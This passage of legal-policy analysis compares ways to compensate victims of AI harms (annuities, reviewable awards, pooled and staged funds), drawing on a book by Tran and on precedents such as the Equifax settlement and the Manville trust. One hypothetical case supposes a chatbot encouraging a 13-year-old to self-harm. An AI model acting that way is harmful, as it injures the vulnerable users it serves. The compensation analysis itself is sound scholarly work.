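Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts AI harms by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurance copes best when it is clear who was hurt and how much they lost. For choosing a form of payment, it also matters how well anyone can predict the loss. No single form suits all four of these harms:

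| Harm | Best fit | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong bodily injury | Funded annuity for care, plus some cash | The need lasts for life, but the developer may not | Care may become more expensive than expected |
| Psychological injury to a minor | Reviewable award, paid from a pooled fund | Nobody can predict the child's adult life | Disputes about what caused later problems |
| Recurring data misuse | Pooled fund that repays losses as they happen | A few people lose a lot and most lose nothing | Hard to trace a fraud to one leak |
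| Mass catastrophe | Pooled fund that pays in stages | Nobody knows the total at first | Victims wait, and may never receive the full amount |

An annuity suits a 25-year-old whose neck was broken by a driverless car, because the need for care is clear from the start and the developer pays for the annuity while it still has money. The person should also get cash to cover past losses and an adapted home. A British-style order for periodic payments linked to carers' wages would protect better against rising costs, but only if somebody more secure than a young AI company owed the payments.

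The life insurer could still fail, so several insurers should each provide part of the annuity. If the state protects up to $500,000 per insurer, covering the full $6.1 million that the most severe paralysis can cost would take 13 insurers, but even three or four would limit the loss if one failed.

An annuity makes less sense for the 13-year-old whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, because nobody knows how large it should be. Suppose such a child has a 60% chance of recovering after $20,000 of treatment, a 30% chance of needing $300,000 over a lifetime, and a 10% chance of losing $2 million because they can never work. The average is $302,000. If every such child received that as a lump sum, most would get far more than they needed, and the worst affected would get about 15% of their loss.

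With a reviewable award, a court could order payment for treatment now and review the amount when the child was, say, 18 and 25. A small developer with one claim would struggle to guarantee the $2 million the child might need, but a fund with $302,000 for each of 1,000 children could probably pay all of them what they turned out to need. Gordon Bale's plan for Canada, in which a defendant pays once and a public board handles later changes, would therefore suit these children better than making the developer return to court.

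The court should decide at the start whether the chatbot caused the original injury, while records of the conversations still exist. Later reviews could then focus on the child's condition, although the two sides might still disagree about the cause of a relapse at 22. To avoid punishing recovery, the fund could follow New Zealand's old rule and let payments rise but not fall, but it would need a larger reserve. American tax law is also an obstacle to adjustable payments, because a qualified assignment requires payments fixed in advance.

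A leak of medical records calls for a different kind of fund. Suppose a leak exposes a million patients, and over the next ten years 1% of them lose an average of $5,000 each to fraud, or $50 million in total. Dividing that sum equally would give every patient $50, which is only 1% of the average loss among the 10,000 who were defrauded. A fund that repaid actual losses would pay those 10,000 people in full and cost the same, apart from the expense of checking claims.

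The settlement over the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax included both kinds of payment. People could claim up to $20,000 for documented losses, and could keep claiming for new losses for several years. People who already had credit monitoring could instead ask for up to $125 in cash, but so many did that each received far less. For an AI leak, the fund would need to stay open long enough to cover a fraud six years later. Many patients' details have leaked more than once, so the fund's administrators might also have to presume that a fraud came from the AI leak if the criminal used the same kind of records.

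After a mass catastrophe, total claims would be uncertain for years. Suppose a fund has $200 billion and forecasts of total claims range from $150 billion to $600 billion. It could safely pay everyone a third of their claim at first, and more later if the forecasts fell. This would avoid the sharp cuts that the Manville trust made after paying its first claimants in full. The fund might need an exception for urgent medical care.

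Each source of money could pay for a different stage of compensation. A $500 million catastrophe bond would give 100,000 people $5,000 each, enough to help with the first few weeks but too little for a pension. Compulsory insurance could provide the next payments. Rival developers could contribute every year, which might suit people who need long-term care, provided the rivals stay in business.

If other sources of payment ran out, victims would depend on governments. Tran doubts that taxpayers should cover the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. Many victims might also live outside the country where the developer paid taxes. A fund set up under American law would have to decide whether to pay them, and whether someone in a country with cheaper care should receive the same amount.
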